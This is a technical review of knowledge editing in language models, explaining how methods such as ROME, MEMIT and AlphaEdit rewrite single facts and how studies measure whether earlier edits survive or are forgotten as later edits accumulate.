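# How earlier knowledge edits in language models survive or are lost as later edits accumulate

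## How a fact is edited into a language model

Knowledge editing is the practice of changing single facts in a trained language model without retraining it. Models pick up errors from their training data, and the world changes after training ends, but a full training run costs too much to repeat whenever a fact changes, such as a country's head of state. Fine-tuning, which continues training on a small set of new examples, is cheaper. But Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* that it alters the weights without constraint and can make the model lose unrelated knowledge. An edit is meant to change the model's answer to one factual question and leave everything else the same. Most practical uses require many edits to the same model, and earlier edits sometimes stop working as later ones are added. How that happens depends on what an edit does to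 the weights.

### Facts, keys and values

Researchers usually write a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, as in "the Space Needle (subject) is located in the city of (relation) Seattle (object)". An edit keeps the subject and the relation and replaces the object, for example with Paris. The edit works in only one direction, so a model edited to locate the Space Needle in Paris may still output the Space Needle as Seattle's iconic landmark. Changing that takes a second edit.

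Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token, called its hidden state, through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which passes information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and adds its output to the hidden state. The feed-forward part consists of two matrices with a simple nonlinear function between them. The best-known editing methods change only the second matrix, W.

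The vector k that enters W is the key, and the vector Wk that comes out is the value. In this view, the key encodes the subject and is used to look up the value, which carries the properties the model associates with that subject. Any matrix can store such pairs. Given a list of keys and their intended values, one can choose W to minimize the total squared error between the vectors it returns and the intended values. All the pairs share the same numbers in W, so changing W for one key usually alters, at least slightly, what it returns for others.

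One reason to look for facts in the feed-forward layers is an experiment in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, by Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022). They took 1,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, could complete correctly, and added noise to the tokens of the subject's name. This cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. They then restored single hidden states from the undamaged run to find out which ones raised the probability again. Restoring the state at the last token of the subject, at layer 15 of 48, raised it by 8.7 percentage points on average. When they restored feed-forward and attention outputs separately at that token, ten neighbouring layers at a time, the feed-forward outputs raised it by up to 6.6 points and the attention outputs by 1.6. They concluded that middle feed-forward layers look up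 a fact when the model processes the end of the subject's name. There are exceptions, such as the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, where the decisive token belongs to "Mitsubishi" and "Electric" hardly matters.

### One edit, step by step

The same paper introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes the matrix W of a single layer (layer 18 in GPT-2 XL). Suppose the edit is meant to make the model give Paris as the location of the Space Needle.

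ROME first computes the key, k. It runs the model on several short texts that end in "Space Needle", each with a different random beginning, and averages the vectors that enter W at the last token of the name. The random beginnings make the key fit the varied contexts in which the name may appear. Because the texts stop at the name, k represents the Space Needle in general and does not depend on the relation being edited, which here is its location.

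ROME then finds the value by freezing all weights and adjusting the output of W at that token with gradient descent, which lowers an error in small repeated steps. The error is high when the model gives Paris a low probability as the completion of "The Space Needle is located in the city of". A second term penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower. After at most 20 steps, the result is the vector v, which would make the model answer "Paris" if W returned it.

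W does not yet return it. The gap is the residual, r = v − Wk, and ROME closes it by replacing W with

W + r(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k).

Multiplying this by k reduces the fraction to r, so the new matrix returns Wk + r, which equals v. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. For any input key, the output changes by a multiple of r, and only that multiple depends on the key.

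That size depends on C, the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, which is the average of kkᵀ over a large sample of them. Meng and colleagues assume that training left W as the least-squares fit to many old key-value pairs. The formula gives the matrix that still fits those pairs as well as possible while fitting the new pair exactly. Nobody can list the old pairs, but the formula needs only C, which Meng and colleagues estimate from 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text.

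C measures how heavily ordinary keys use each direction in the space of keys, and C⁻¹ shifts the update away from the heavily used directions. Suppose keys have just two coordinates, and ordinary keys are large in the first and small in the second, so that C has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the key to edit is (1, 1), then without C the key (1, 0), which lies in the heavily used direction, would receive half of r. With C it receives about 1 per cent of r, while (1, 1) still receives all of it.

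ROME computes C once, from ordinary text, before any edits. The formula therefore protects typical keys on average, but it contains no information about which facts earlier edits changed.

### Other editors

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022) extended ROME to edit many facts at once. The method, MEMIT, collects the keys of all the new facts in a matrix K₁ and their residuals in a matrix R, and adds RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹ to W. Here C₀ is C multiplied by a weight (15,000 for the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J) that sets how much the old keys count relative to the new ones. MEMIT minimises the total error over old and new pairs, so an individual edit may not be exact. It also spreads the change over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J), starting with the lowest. At each layer, MEMIT divides the remaining residual by the number of layers not yet edited,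 and recomputes the keys because edits to lower layers change the layer's input.

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) takes the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, finds the directions in which these keys have almost no component, and projects every update onto those directions. The update then barely changes the values of ordinary keys. The protection is approximate because real keys usually have some component in every direction, so AlphaEdit treats any direction with an eigenvalue up to 0.01 as unused. It also penalises changes at the keys of earlier edits.

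*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) relates ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit through a single objective, a weighted sum of the squared error on the new facts and the squared error on the old ones. MEMIT minimises this sum. If the weight on the new facts grows without limit, the edits become exact, as in ROME. If the weight on the old facts does so instead, the update has to stay in the unused directions, as in AlphaEdit.

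Papers on editing mostly use fine-tuning as a baseline. It changes the weights by gradient descent until the new answer is probable. Researchers often change only one feed-forward matrix, and they sometimes limit how far each weight can move. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) freeze W and add to it the product of two thin matrices. Gradient descent trains only these two matrices on the new facts, and they have far fewer entries than W.

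MEND uses a second network, trained in advance on many example edits, to turn the raw gradient for a new fact into a low-rank weight update, typically for the last few layers. Meng and colleagues report that such a network makes an edit in about a tenth of a second, compared with two seconds for ROME on GPT-2 XL, though training the network beforehand takes hours to days.

GRACE and WISE leave the original weights unchanged and store the edits in a side memory. GRACE attaches a list of entries to one layer. Each entry has a key (the hidden state that the edited prompt produces at that layer), a trained value and a radius. When the hidden state of a new input falls within the radius of a stored key, the stored value replaces the layer's output. WISE copies the second feed-forward matrix of one layer and trains the edits into the copy. A threshold on the layer's activations determines whether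 an input goes through the copy or the original.

### Batches and sequences

Batch editing inserts many facts with a single weight change. Sequential editing applies edits one after another, each to the model left by the previous edits. In the notation of Liu and colleagues, the matrix after edit i + 1 depends only on the matrix after edit i and the new key and value, unless the editor keeps extra records.

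In a batch, the editor measures every residual on the same starting matrix, and the least-squares solution finds a compromise among all the facts at once, so no edit is older than any other. Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 facts into GPT-J this way, and 98.9 per cent of the edits worked, so the edited layers evidently have room for that many. They had first excluded contradictory requests, which give different objects for the same subject and relation. A sequence can contain such requests, since whoever makes the first edit cannot know what the later ones will be. After the first edit in a sequence, the editor also measures each residual on a matrix that earlier edits have changed.

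Many experiments mix the two procedures, so their edit counts are easy to misread. Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, made 2,000 sequential edits in batches of 100, as in the original AlphaEdit experiments. This required 20 successive weight updates, whereas ROME would need 2,000 for the same number of edits.

### How researchers test an edit

Nearly all of this work uses three measures. Efficacy is the share of edits for which the model gives the new answer to the exact prompt used in the edit. Generalisation is the same share for paraphrases of that prompt. Locality, which many papers call specificity, is the share of questions about other subjects that the model still answers as it should. Some papers also measure fluency by the variety of words in generated text, because a damaged model tends to repeat itself.

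The test set determines what counts as giving the new answer. CounterFact, which Meng and colleagues built to test ROME, contains 21,919 records, each specifying a false fact to be edited into the model. One record moves Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The edit counts as effective if, after "The headquarters of Gazi University is in", the model assigns Glasgow a higher probability than Ankara, even if it assigns a third city a higher probability than either. Two paraphrases of the prompt test generalisation. Ten prompts about other institutions in Ankara test locality, which requires Ankara to remain more probable than Glasgow. Meng and colleagues chose these institutions because subjects that share a property with the edited one probably have similar internal vectors and are the most likely to change by accident.

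Their results for GPT-2 XL on 7,500 CounterFact records, with one fact edited at a time, show how much the measures can differ. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | Efficacy | Generalisation | Locality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with capped weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

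Every editor makes the model give the new answer to the prompt used in training. Fine-tuning and MEND also cause wrong answers about neighbouring subjects. Capping the weight changes protects those neighbours, but the edit then works less well on paraphrases. In the row without an editor, the false answer is already more probable than the true one in 22.2 per cent of cases, so the baseline for efficacy is well above zero.

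ZsRE, the other common test set, consists of questions with true answers, such as the year in which the Panzer 58 was commissioned. Its criterion for success is stricter, since the right answer has to be the model's top prediction. Its locality test, which uses one randomly chosen unrelated question, is weaker. In the GPT-2 XL experiments of Meng and colleagues, every editor scored between 23 and 25 per cent on this test, about the same as the unedited model, even though some clearly damaged neighbouring facts on CounterFact. Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, found that after successful edits in question form, as in ZsRE, the model failed to produce the new answer about 70 per cent of the time when they rephrased the question as a sentence to complete. They used CounterFact for their own experiments.

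In both datasets, most edits concern a subject that no other edit shares. CounterFact's 21,919 records cover 20,391 subjects, so at most 7 per cent of the records repeat a subject from an earlier record, and Gupta and colleagues drew samples in which no subject occurs twice. A long run of edits from either dataset will therefore seldom write to the same address twice.

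## How the retention of an edit is measured

An edit is retained if it worked right after it was made and still works after later edits. Measuring retention therefore requires asking the same question twice, once immediately after the edit and once later. Many experiments skip the first test and ask all the questions only once, after the last edit, then report the share of correct answers. But a wrong answer at that point can have causes other than forgetting. For example, the edit may never have worked.

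### Failures that look like forgetting

If a model gets an edited fact wrong after later edits, it may never have learned the fact. *KnowledgeSmith* (2025) reports a small experiment with five facts edited one after another. Accuracy right after each fact's own edit was only 48 to 62 per cent, and later edits lowered it by at most 1.5 points. Average accuracy over the five facts was 54.4 per cent when measured right after each edit and 53.5 per cent after the fifth edit, so hardly anything was lost. The final average alone would suggest that the model had forgotten nearly half of what it had learned.

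An edit may also work only in its original wording. In *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models*, Nikandrou, Pantazopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught models that take both images and text to name things such as regional musical instruments. With a single edit to Qwen3-VL (4B), GRACE produced the right name for 99.5 per cent of the original questions but only 2.4 per cent of the paraphrased ones. *UniEdit* (2025) reports that GRACE's performance barely changes over a long run of edits, although its accuracy on related inputs is almost the same as the unedited model's. A flat retention curve for GRACE therefore mostly describes answers to exact prompts. A paraphrase that fails at the end of the run also failed at the start, so its failure is not evidence of forgetting.

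An edit can also stop working for paraphrases while it still works in the original wording. SERAC stores edits as text in a cache and doesn't change the model's weights. A classifier decides whether a new question concerns a stored edit, and if it does, a second model answers with that edit in its input. *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested SERAC with the image-and-text model BLIP2-OPT. After 100 further edits, accuracy in the original wording was unchanged at about 90 per cent, but accuracy on paraphrases had dropped from 89 to 35 per cent. So retention has to be measured separately for each wording, relative to what initially worked in that wording.

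Finally, the whole model may have failed. When Huang and colleagues used MEND for sequential editing, the models began to output invalid numbers instead of probabilities after about 14 edits in MiniGPT-4, about 20 in LLaVA and 50 in BLIP2-OPT. Such a model gets every question wrong, including those unrelated to the edits. To detect this, evaluators need to test unrelated questions or at least read the generated text.

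A single average after the last edit can have several explanations. If 50 of 100 edits work at the end, perhaps 50 failed from the start and the model kept the rest. Perhaps all 100 worked at first and the model later lost half of them, or the editor damaged the model halfway through and it now gets half the questions right by luck. Averaging over several kinds of test obscures retention further. When Nikandrou and colleagues plot the mean of their measures against the number of edits, GRACE and one version of WISE look comparatively stable. The separate scores show that both methods look stable because they leave unrelated answers unchanged, while their success on the edited questions declines.

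### A matrix of edits and tests

Repeating the tests during the sequence gives a fuller record. In *ForgetBench*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make 500 edits in a row and, after every ten, test all the edits made so far. Some questions are about the ages of invented people, and others are multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network.

The results form a matrix Z, where Z[t,i] is 1 if the model answers the question for edit i correctly in test round t, and 0 otherwise. With k edits between rounds, the load in round t is tk, and the age of edit i is Δ = tk − i. Two invented sequences of four edits, with a test after each edit (k = 1), illustrate the measures. In case A, every edit survives exactly one later edit. In case B, all edits survive until the third edit, which erases them all, and no new edit succeeds from then on.

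| Test after edit | Case A: results for edits 1, 2, 3, 4 | Case B: results for edits 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| 4 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

*Edit success* is the average of Z[t,tk], the result for the newest edit in each test round. With 500 edits and a round after every ten, it includes only 50 of them. The other 450 are first tested after one to nine later edits, so the matrix does not show whether they worked right after they were made.

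The *retention score* is the share of correct answers on all earlier edits in each round, averaged over the rounds. An edit that failed from the start lowers the score as much as one that the model forgot, so the score does not strictly measure retention. Each round has the same weight, although the first covers nine earlier edits and the last covers 499.

The *retention curve*, F(Δ), is the average of Z[t,i] over all entries with tk − i = Δ. In case A it is 1, 1, 0, 0 for ages 0 to 3. In case B it is 1/2, 1/3, 0, 0. F(1) in case B is the average of 1, 0 and 0, the results for edit 1 after edit 2, edit 2 after edit 3, and edit 3 after edit 4. The curve is less reliable at higher ages because it averages fewer results there. In a run of 500 edits, F(0) averages 50 results, but each point from age 490 onwards depends on a single result. To reduce the noise, Gu and colleagues average the curve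 over blocks of ten ages.

The *half-life* is the age at which F first drops to half of F(0), with straight lines between neighbouring points. In case A the threshold is 1/2, and the curve falls from 1 at age 1 to 0 at age 2, so the half-life is 1.5. In case B the threshold is 1/4, and the curve falls from 1/3 to 0 between the same ages, so the half-life is 1.25. Because the threshold depends on F(0), an editor that almost never works can have a long half-life. On the invented people with Llama-3 8B, WISE has a longer half-life than AlphaEdit (52 edits compared with 39), although its edit success is 0.02 and AlphaEdit's is 0.56.

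The *area under the curve* is the mean of F over all ages, so an editor scores well only if its edits work at first and continue to work. Gu and colleagues also report *decay*, the average drop in F from one age to the next. The intermediate values cancel, so decay equals F(0) minus the last value of F, divided by the number of steps. A curve that collapses at once and one that collapses only at the end can therefore have the same decay. An editor that never works has a decay of zero, which is meant to be the ideal value.

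*Temporal consistency* measures how often a model's correct answers about individual edits stay correct in the next round. It equals 1 − N_forget/N_acc, where N_acc is the number of correct answers that have a later test and N_forget is the number of those that are wrong in the next round.

These are the scores for the two cases. The retention score leaves out the first test, when there are no earlier edits.

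| Measure | Case A | Case B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share correct after the last edit | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Edit success | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Retention score | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Half-life, in edits | 1.50 | 1.25 |
| Area under the curve | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Decay, per edit | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Temporal consistency | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Case B has the lower decay although it ends with nothing, because it starts from a lower F(0).

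Temporal consistency can be misleading in a similar way. MEMIT on Qwen-2.5 has a temporal consistency of 0.986 but a retention score of 0.059. Temporal consistency ignores wrong answers unless they follow a correct one, so a few stable correct answers are enough for a high value. For example, a damaged model might answer "37" whenever someone asks for a person's age. If 10 of the 500 edits require that answer, the model gets those 10 right in every round. Its temporal consistency is then 1, although it answers only 2 per cent of the questions correctly. Gu and colleagues similarly attribute MEMIT's high value to predictions that no longer change.

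The result also depends on how far apart the tests are. An edit that stops working before its first test adds nothing to either count, so this measure mostly misses very fast forgetting. Temporal consistency also covers only one interval. If every correct answer had a 90 per cent chance of surviving each interval and never came back once lost, only about half a per cent would survive the 49 intervals between the first round and the last.

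Gu and colleagues add two measures to detect narrow edits and damaged models. They define *generalisation* as accuracy on paraphrased questions minus accuracy on the original ones. A strongly negative value means that the edit depends on the wording of the question. A value near zero is a good result only if accuracy on the original questions is high, because an editor that fails on both versions also scores zero. *Fluency* is the share of generated words that appear in an English word list, extended with numbers and the letters of the answer options. It drops when a model produces strings of commas, as one did when asked for Mike Rivera's age, but the model that always answers "37" would still get the maximum score because numbers count as words.

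### Tests after a fixed number of later edits

Huang and colleagues test edits after a fixed gap of 10, 20, 50 or 100 later edits, with each gap corresponding to one age on the retention curve. When they fine-tuned a late language layer of LLaVA-1.5, accuracy on the edited questions fell from 99.9 per cent without later edits to 88.6 per cent at a gap of 10 and 72.3 per cent at a gap of 100. For BLIP2-OPT with a fine-tuned vision module, accuracy fell from 99.5 to 28.0 per cent at a gap of 10 and changed little at larger gaps. Because the smallest gap was 10, the results do not show how this loss developed over the first 10 later edits.

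*SAKE* (Yang, Piao and colleagues, 2026) edits how a model identifies sounds, such as making it identify a frog's call as a dog's, and measures retention at gaps of 0 to 5 later edits. It uses ten sequences of ten edits, and no label appears twice in a sequence, which rules out contradictory edits. Large gaps normally have fewer results than small ones, because only the early edits in a sequence have enough later edits after them. *SAKE* therefore follows only the first five edits of each sequence, which gives 50 results at every gap. It also reports repetitive or nonsensical output separately from forgetting. Several editing methods with steeply falling curves, including MEND on two of the three models, led to such output, so their curves partly reflect the failure of the model.

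A more general definition comes from the survey by Wang and colleagues. Their *retainability* is the average change in accuracy from one edit to the next:

(1/(n − 1)) × Σ [accuracy after edit i + 1 − accuracy after edit i],

with i running from 1 to n − 1. They distinguish it from *scalability*, which compares edits made separately with the same edits made together. As with decay, the intermediate terms cancel, and only the last accuracy minus the first remains, divided by n − 1. Accuracies of 100, 100, 100 and 40 per cent give the same result as 100, 40, 40 and 40, namely −20 points per edit. The formula also has no separate term for old edits. If accuracy covers all edits made so far, a new edit that works can hide the loss of an old one.

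### Why age and load are hard to separate

A retention curve can fall even when edits do not wear out with age, as case B shows. In each of its four tests, all the edits give the same result, whatever their age. The curve falls only because the older ages do not occur until the later tests, after the third edit has ruined the model. Half of the age-0 results come from before the damage, but none of the age-2 results do. The half-lives of the two cases, 1.5 and 1.25, make both look like ordinary forgetting at slightly different speeds, although age plays no part in case B.

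The same problem affects any curve that pools results from a growing sequence, because an edit with 400 later edits exists only in a model that has received at least 401. In a run of 500 edits with a test every ten, the average load is 255 for results at age 0, 380 at age 250, and 500 from age 490 onwards. Keeping the number of results equal does not remove this link between age and load. In the design of Yang and colleagues, the average load rises from 3 edits at gap 0 to 8 at gap 5. When edits are tested at a fixed gap in a sequence much longer than the gap, the average load changes less from one gap to the next, but most of the results then come from heavily edited models.

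SERAC is probably a real example. Huang and colleagues plot its accuracy on paraphrases against the gap and find that accuracy falls as the gap grows. They attribute the fall to the cache filling up with edits, which makes a paraphrased question more likely to retrieve the wrong one. If they are right, the fall is caused by the number of edits in the cache, and a new edit in a full cache should be affected as much as an old one.

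Retention studies can reduce the confusion by testing one model at one load and comparing early edits with late ones. This corresponds to reading along a row of the matrix. After the fourth edit, case A has 0, 0, 1, 1, which shows an effect of age, while case B has 0, 0, 0, 0. *MEMOIR* (2025) uses this design for 1,000 edits to a LLaMA-3 model and reports accuracy for each successive group of 100. After all 1,000 edits, AlphaEdit has an accuracy of 0.71 on the first 100. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) also makes 1,000 edits and then plots a score for each one. AlphaEdit does well on the last 200 and much worse on the first 200. Nikandrou and colleagues compare the earliest and the last quarter of their edits in the final model.

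*Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation* (2026) uses a variant that retests the first 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 edits after the model has received 10,000. All four groups are tested after the same total number of edits, but each larger group includes the smaller ones, which makes differences between early and later edits harder to see.

Even at a fixed load, some of the failures may be edits that never took. This matters most for late edits, which go into a model that earlier edits have already changed. If a third of the late edits never take and the model later forgets a third of the early ones, the two groups end up with the same accuracy, and the forgetting disappears from view. The comparison should therefore count only edits that worked when the editor made them. If sᵢ is 1 for an edit that passed a test right after it was made and 0 otherwise, the retention of a group of edits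 in round t is

Σ sᵢ Z[t,i] / Σ sᵢ,

with both sums over the edits in that group. Every edit then needs its own immediate test, which a schedule with a test every ten edits does not provide. In case A, all four edits count, and after the last one the late pair has a retention of 1 and the early pair a retention of 0. In case B, edits 3 and 4 drop out because they never worked, so there is no late group left to compare. Tests at lower loads, before the model breaks down, are the only way to look for an effect of age there.

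Counting only successful edits also introduces a bias, because an edit that succeeds in a badly changed model may be unusually easy. A random order at least prevents the early edits from being easier or harder as a group. Nikandrou and colleagues repeat their runs in five random orders, so the same edit can come early in one run and late in another. A study with such data could compare each edit's retention in early and late positions, using only edits that succeeded in both.

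No schedule of tests can vary an edit's age, its position in the sequence and the load independently, because age equals load minus position. At a fixed load, the oldest edits are always the ones made when the model had changed least, so they may be stored differently. *HiEdit* (2026) instead follows a fixed group of edits, the first 500 of a long run, as later edits accumulate. Each edit's position then stays the same, but age and load rise together.

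A third comparison is between edits of the same age as the load grows. At age 0, the successive results are 1, 1, 1, 1 in case A and 1, 1, 0, 0 in case B. The two zeros show the breakdown in case B directly, because those edits had no time to age.

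## What happens to earlier edits over a long sequence

As a sequence of edits grows, a model may forget earlier edits gradually, losing a few at a time while new edits still work. It may also forget them suddenly, with most failing within one or a few weight updates. Sudden forgetting usually comes with collapse, in which the model fails at tasks unrelated to the edits. However, a collapsed model can still pass tests of its edits.

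### Early experiments with ROME and MEMIT

In 2024, Gupta and colleagues edited GPT-J and GPT2-XL one record at a time, using four random samples of 1,000 CounterFact records. No subject occurred twice in a sample, so no later edit was meant to replace an earlier one. About every ten edits, they counted how many edits had been forgotten, meaning that they had once worked but no longer did.

With MEND, GPT-J lost its earlier edits almost at once, and new edits failed too. Fine-tuning one layer, with a cap on how far the weights could move, made new edits work reliably, but the model never retained more than a handful of old ones. With ROME, nearly every new edit worked and the model lost old ones slowly until a turning point, which came after only 100 edits in some samples and close to 1,000 in others. The model then lost nearly all its earlier edits, new edits began to fail, and scores on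 four language tasks, including sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, dropped abruptly. Accuracy on neighbouring subjects had fallen steadily from the start, so the edits were already affecting other facts before the turning point.

A single edit, which Gupta and colleagues called a *disabling edit*, caused the turning point. It inserted its own fact but moved the edited layer very far from its original weights. Disabling edits did the same when made first on an unedited model, where they moved the weights about 400 times as far, on average, as ordinary edits did. The sudden loss is therefore not evidence of a limit on how many edits one layer can hold.

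*Rebuilding ROME* (Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli, 2024) traced disabling edits to an inconsistency in how ROME's original code computed the key, though Gupta and colleagues had earlier thought these edits were a fundamental limitation of the method. Some parts of the update formula used a key averaged over copies of the prompt with random text in front, and others used the key of the prompt alone. The denominator kᵀC⁻¹k is always positive with a single key, but mixing the two keys can bring it close to zero, which makes the update enormous. After the code was changed to use the same key throughout, long sequences of edits no longer made the model collapse.

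In the 2024 experiments, Gupta and colleagues also used MEMIT to make 2,000 edits to GPT-J, again one at a time. Not every new edit worked, but the model lost only about a third as many earlier edits as with ROME, and sudden forgetting began only after about 1,400 edits. The edit that triggered it did no such damage when they made it first, so the earlier edits must have contributed to the collapse. A warning sign appeared in GPT2-XL, which lost the ability to detect paraphrases long before its edits suddenly failed.

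Other experiments from that year found that models tolerated even fewer edits. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, tested general abilities such as arithmetic and reading comprehension. With most editing methods, Llama2-7B kept these abilities for fewer than about 20 single edits, although PMET, a method related to MEMIT, did little harm even after hundreds. After 10,000 single edits with ROME, MEMIT or PMET, the models answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

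### Forgetting over 500 edits

In ForgetBench, Gu and colleagues compared MEMIT, WISE, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit on four newer models. UltraEdit is a method for long sequences that needs no prior training and no stored record of edits. Each cell of the table gives two retention scores over 500 edits, the first for the ages of invented people and the second for multiple-choice questions about a simulated social network.

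| Model | MEMIT | WISE | UltraEdit | AlphaEdit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0 / 0 | 0.04 / 0.28 | 0.03 / 0.56 | 0.28 / 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0 / 0 | 0.03 / 0.26 | 0.02 / 0.51 | 0.73 / 0.66 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.06 / 0.11 | 0.04 / 0.32 | 0.04 / 0.59 | 0.89 / 0.69 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.03 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.78 |

Many of the low scores have little to do with forgetting. With WISE and UltraEdit, even the newest edits worked at most 12 per cent of the time on the questions about ages, so there was little to forget. With MEMIT, both Llama models evidently collapsed almost immediately, since they failed every test, including the one after the first ten edits, and hardly any of their output was real words.

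Only AlphaEdit taught the models enough ages for the retention curve to mean much. Its results still differ greatly from model to model:

| Model | Edit success | Retention score | Half-life, in edits | Paraphrase accuracy minus original accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.56 | 0.275 | 39 | −0.053 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.98 | 0.733 | 236 | −0.161 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.92 | 0.885 | 452 | −0.559 |
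| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 1.00 | 0.979 | over 500 | −0.930 |

The short half-life on Llama-3 8B probably reflects general damage as well as forgetting, since only 31 per cent of the words in its output were valid. DeepSeek-R1 7B, by contrast, forgot almost nothing when the question had its original wording. But its accuracy on paraphrases was 0.93 lower, which leaves only about 5 per cent of them correct. The model could answer "How old is Benjamin White?" but would usually fail on "What is Benjamin White's age?". Paraphrasing reduced the number of correct answers by roughly three-fifths on Qwen-2.5 and by about a fifth on the two Llama models. These figures pool all the tests, so they do not show whether the paraphrases failed from the start or stopped working later.

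The social-network questions need a different baseline, because each has four options and a model that guesses scores about 0.25. WISE's scores of 0.26 to 0.43 are not far above that. Guessing also inflates the half-life. If the newest edits work 30 per cent of the time, accuracy has to drop to 15 per cent to reach the half-life, but a model that guesses will stay near 25 per cent. This is why WISE has half-lives of 271 to 448 edits on these questions, although it taught the models very little.

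UltraEdit's scores rise much more, from 0.03 to 0.56 on Llama-3 8B. Gu and colleagues suggest that the model can reach a relational fact in more than one way, through connected people and events. The answer format may also raise scores, because some correct options are easy to guess, such as NationalGeographic as the account that discussed AI and space missions. The results don't include scores for unedited models, which would show how often this happens.

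Gu and colleagues also report that recall of relational facts can rise with age, based on negative decay values in three runs: AlphaEdit on Qwen-2.5 and DeepSeek-R1, and UltraEdit on Qwen-2.5. The plotted curves go up and down, but on average these models answered questions about older edits less well. Mean accuracy over all ages was 0.58, 0.69 and 0.61 in the three runs, compared with 0.96, 0.94 and 0.74 for the newest edits. Decay is calculated only from the two ends of the curve, and the last point, at age 499, is a single result for the very first edit. All three negative values match what the formula gives if the model happened to answer that one question correctly. For UltraEdit, for example, the curve would start at 0.74 and end at 1, and (0.74 − 1)/499 is about −0.0005, the value in the results.

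### AlphaEdit after thousands of edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit on up to 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan repeated the experiments in 2026 and extended them to 10,000 edits. The table shows efficacy (in per cent) on CounterFact over all edits made so far.

| Model | Before editing | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama3.2-3B | 11.2 | 97.5 | 48.2 | 47.5 |
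| Llama3-8B | 7.8 | 99.3 | 49.0 | 69.4 |
| GPT2-XL | 22.1 | 99.5 | 49.2 | 48.5 |
| GPT-J | 15.7 | 99.8 | 48.3 | 97.8 |

CounterFact only compares the new answer with the old one, so a model that ranks the two at random gets about half of the edits right. An efficacy near 50 per cent therefore does not mean that half the edits survived. If the original answers had returned, efficacy would have gone back to between 8 and 22 per cent. At 5,000 edits, accuracy on paraphrases and on neighbouring subjects was also close to 50 per cent in all four models, so they had apparently lost both the new answers and the old ones.

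The partial recoveries are harder to explain. On Llama3-8B, the 69 per cent at 10,000 edits could combine 5,000 early edits still at chance with 5,000 later ones of which about 90 per cent worked. This cannot explain GPT-J's recovery. Even if all its later edits worked, about 96 per cent of the first 5,000 must have worked too, although the model had earlier been at chance on them. If earlier weight changes had destroyed those edits, later changes would be unlikely to restore them by accident.

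Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J recovered or the evaluation was flawed. Their general tests give another reason to doubt the low point. Llama3-8B's scores on several language tasks began to fall steadily only after roughly 5,000 to 7,000 edits, and a model that still did those tasks fairly well at 5,000 edits should have done better than chance on simple questions about neighbouring subjects.

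In an independent study, *Lifelong Sequential Knowledge Editing without Model Degradation*, Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues (2025) also used AlphaEdit to make 10,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100. They measured an efficacy of 73 per cent on Llama3-8B, close to the 69 per cent in the reproduction. But on GPT2-XL they measured 89 per cent, where Suresh and Hariharan found 48 per cent. Because nearly the same experiment gave such different results, neither GPT2-XL figure is a reliable estimate of how many edits that model can retain.

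How well AlphaEdit works also depends on the model's design. After 2,000 edits, Suresh and Hariharan measured an efficacy of 99.8 per cent on Qwen2.5-3B but only 49 per cent on Phi3-3.8B and 45 per cent on Gemma2-2B. Phi3 had already scored 46 per cent before any edit, so its edits probably never worked. Gemma2 normalises the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state, a step that AlphaEdit's calculation does not account for. Suresh and Hariharan suspect that this rescales the edit and keeps it from producing the intended change.

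### Why the results disagree

The results conflict most for AlphaEdit on Llama-3 8B. Its retention score was 0.275 over 500 edits in ForgetBench, but its efficacy was 99 per cent after 2,000 edits in the reproduction.

CounterFact's lenient scoring explains only part of this, because Suresh and Hariharan also used ZsRE, which has a stricter criterion, and Llama3-8B still scored 94 per cent after 2,000 edits. Both tests, however, rely on the probabilities a model assigns after a fixed prompt. When the edited models wrote longer text, it was often incoherent, and fixing a suspected bug in the text-generation code did not solve the problem. ForgetBench includes written answers, so this kind of damage is more likely to lower its scores.

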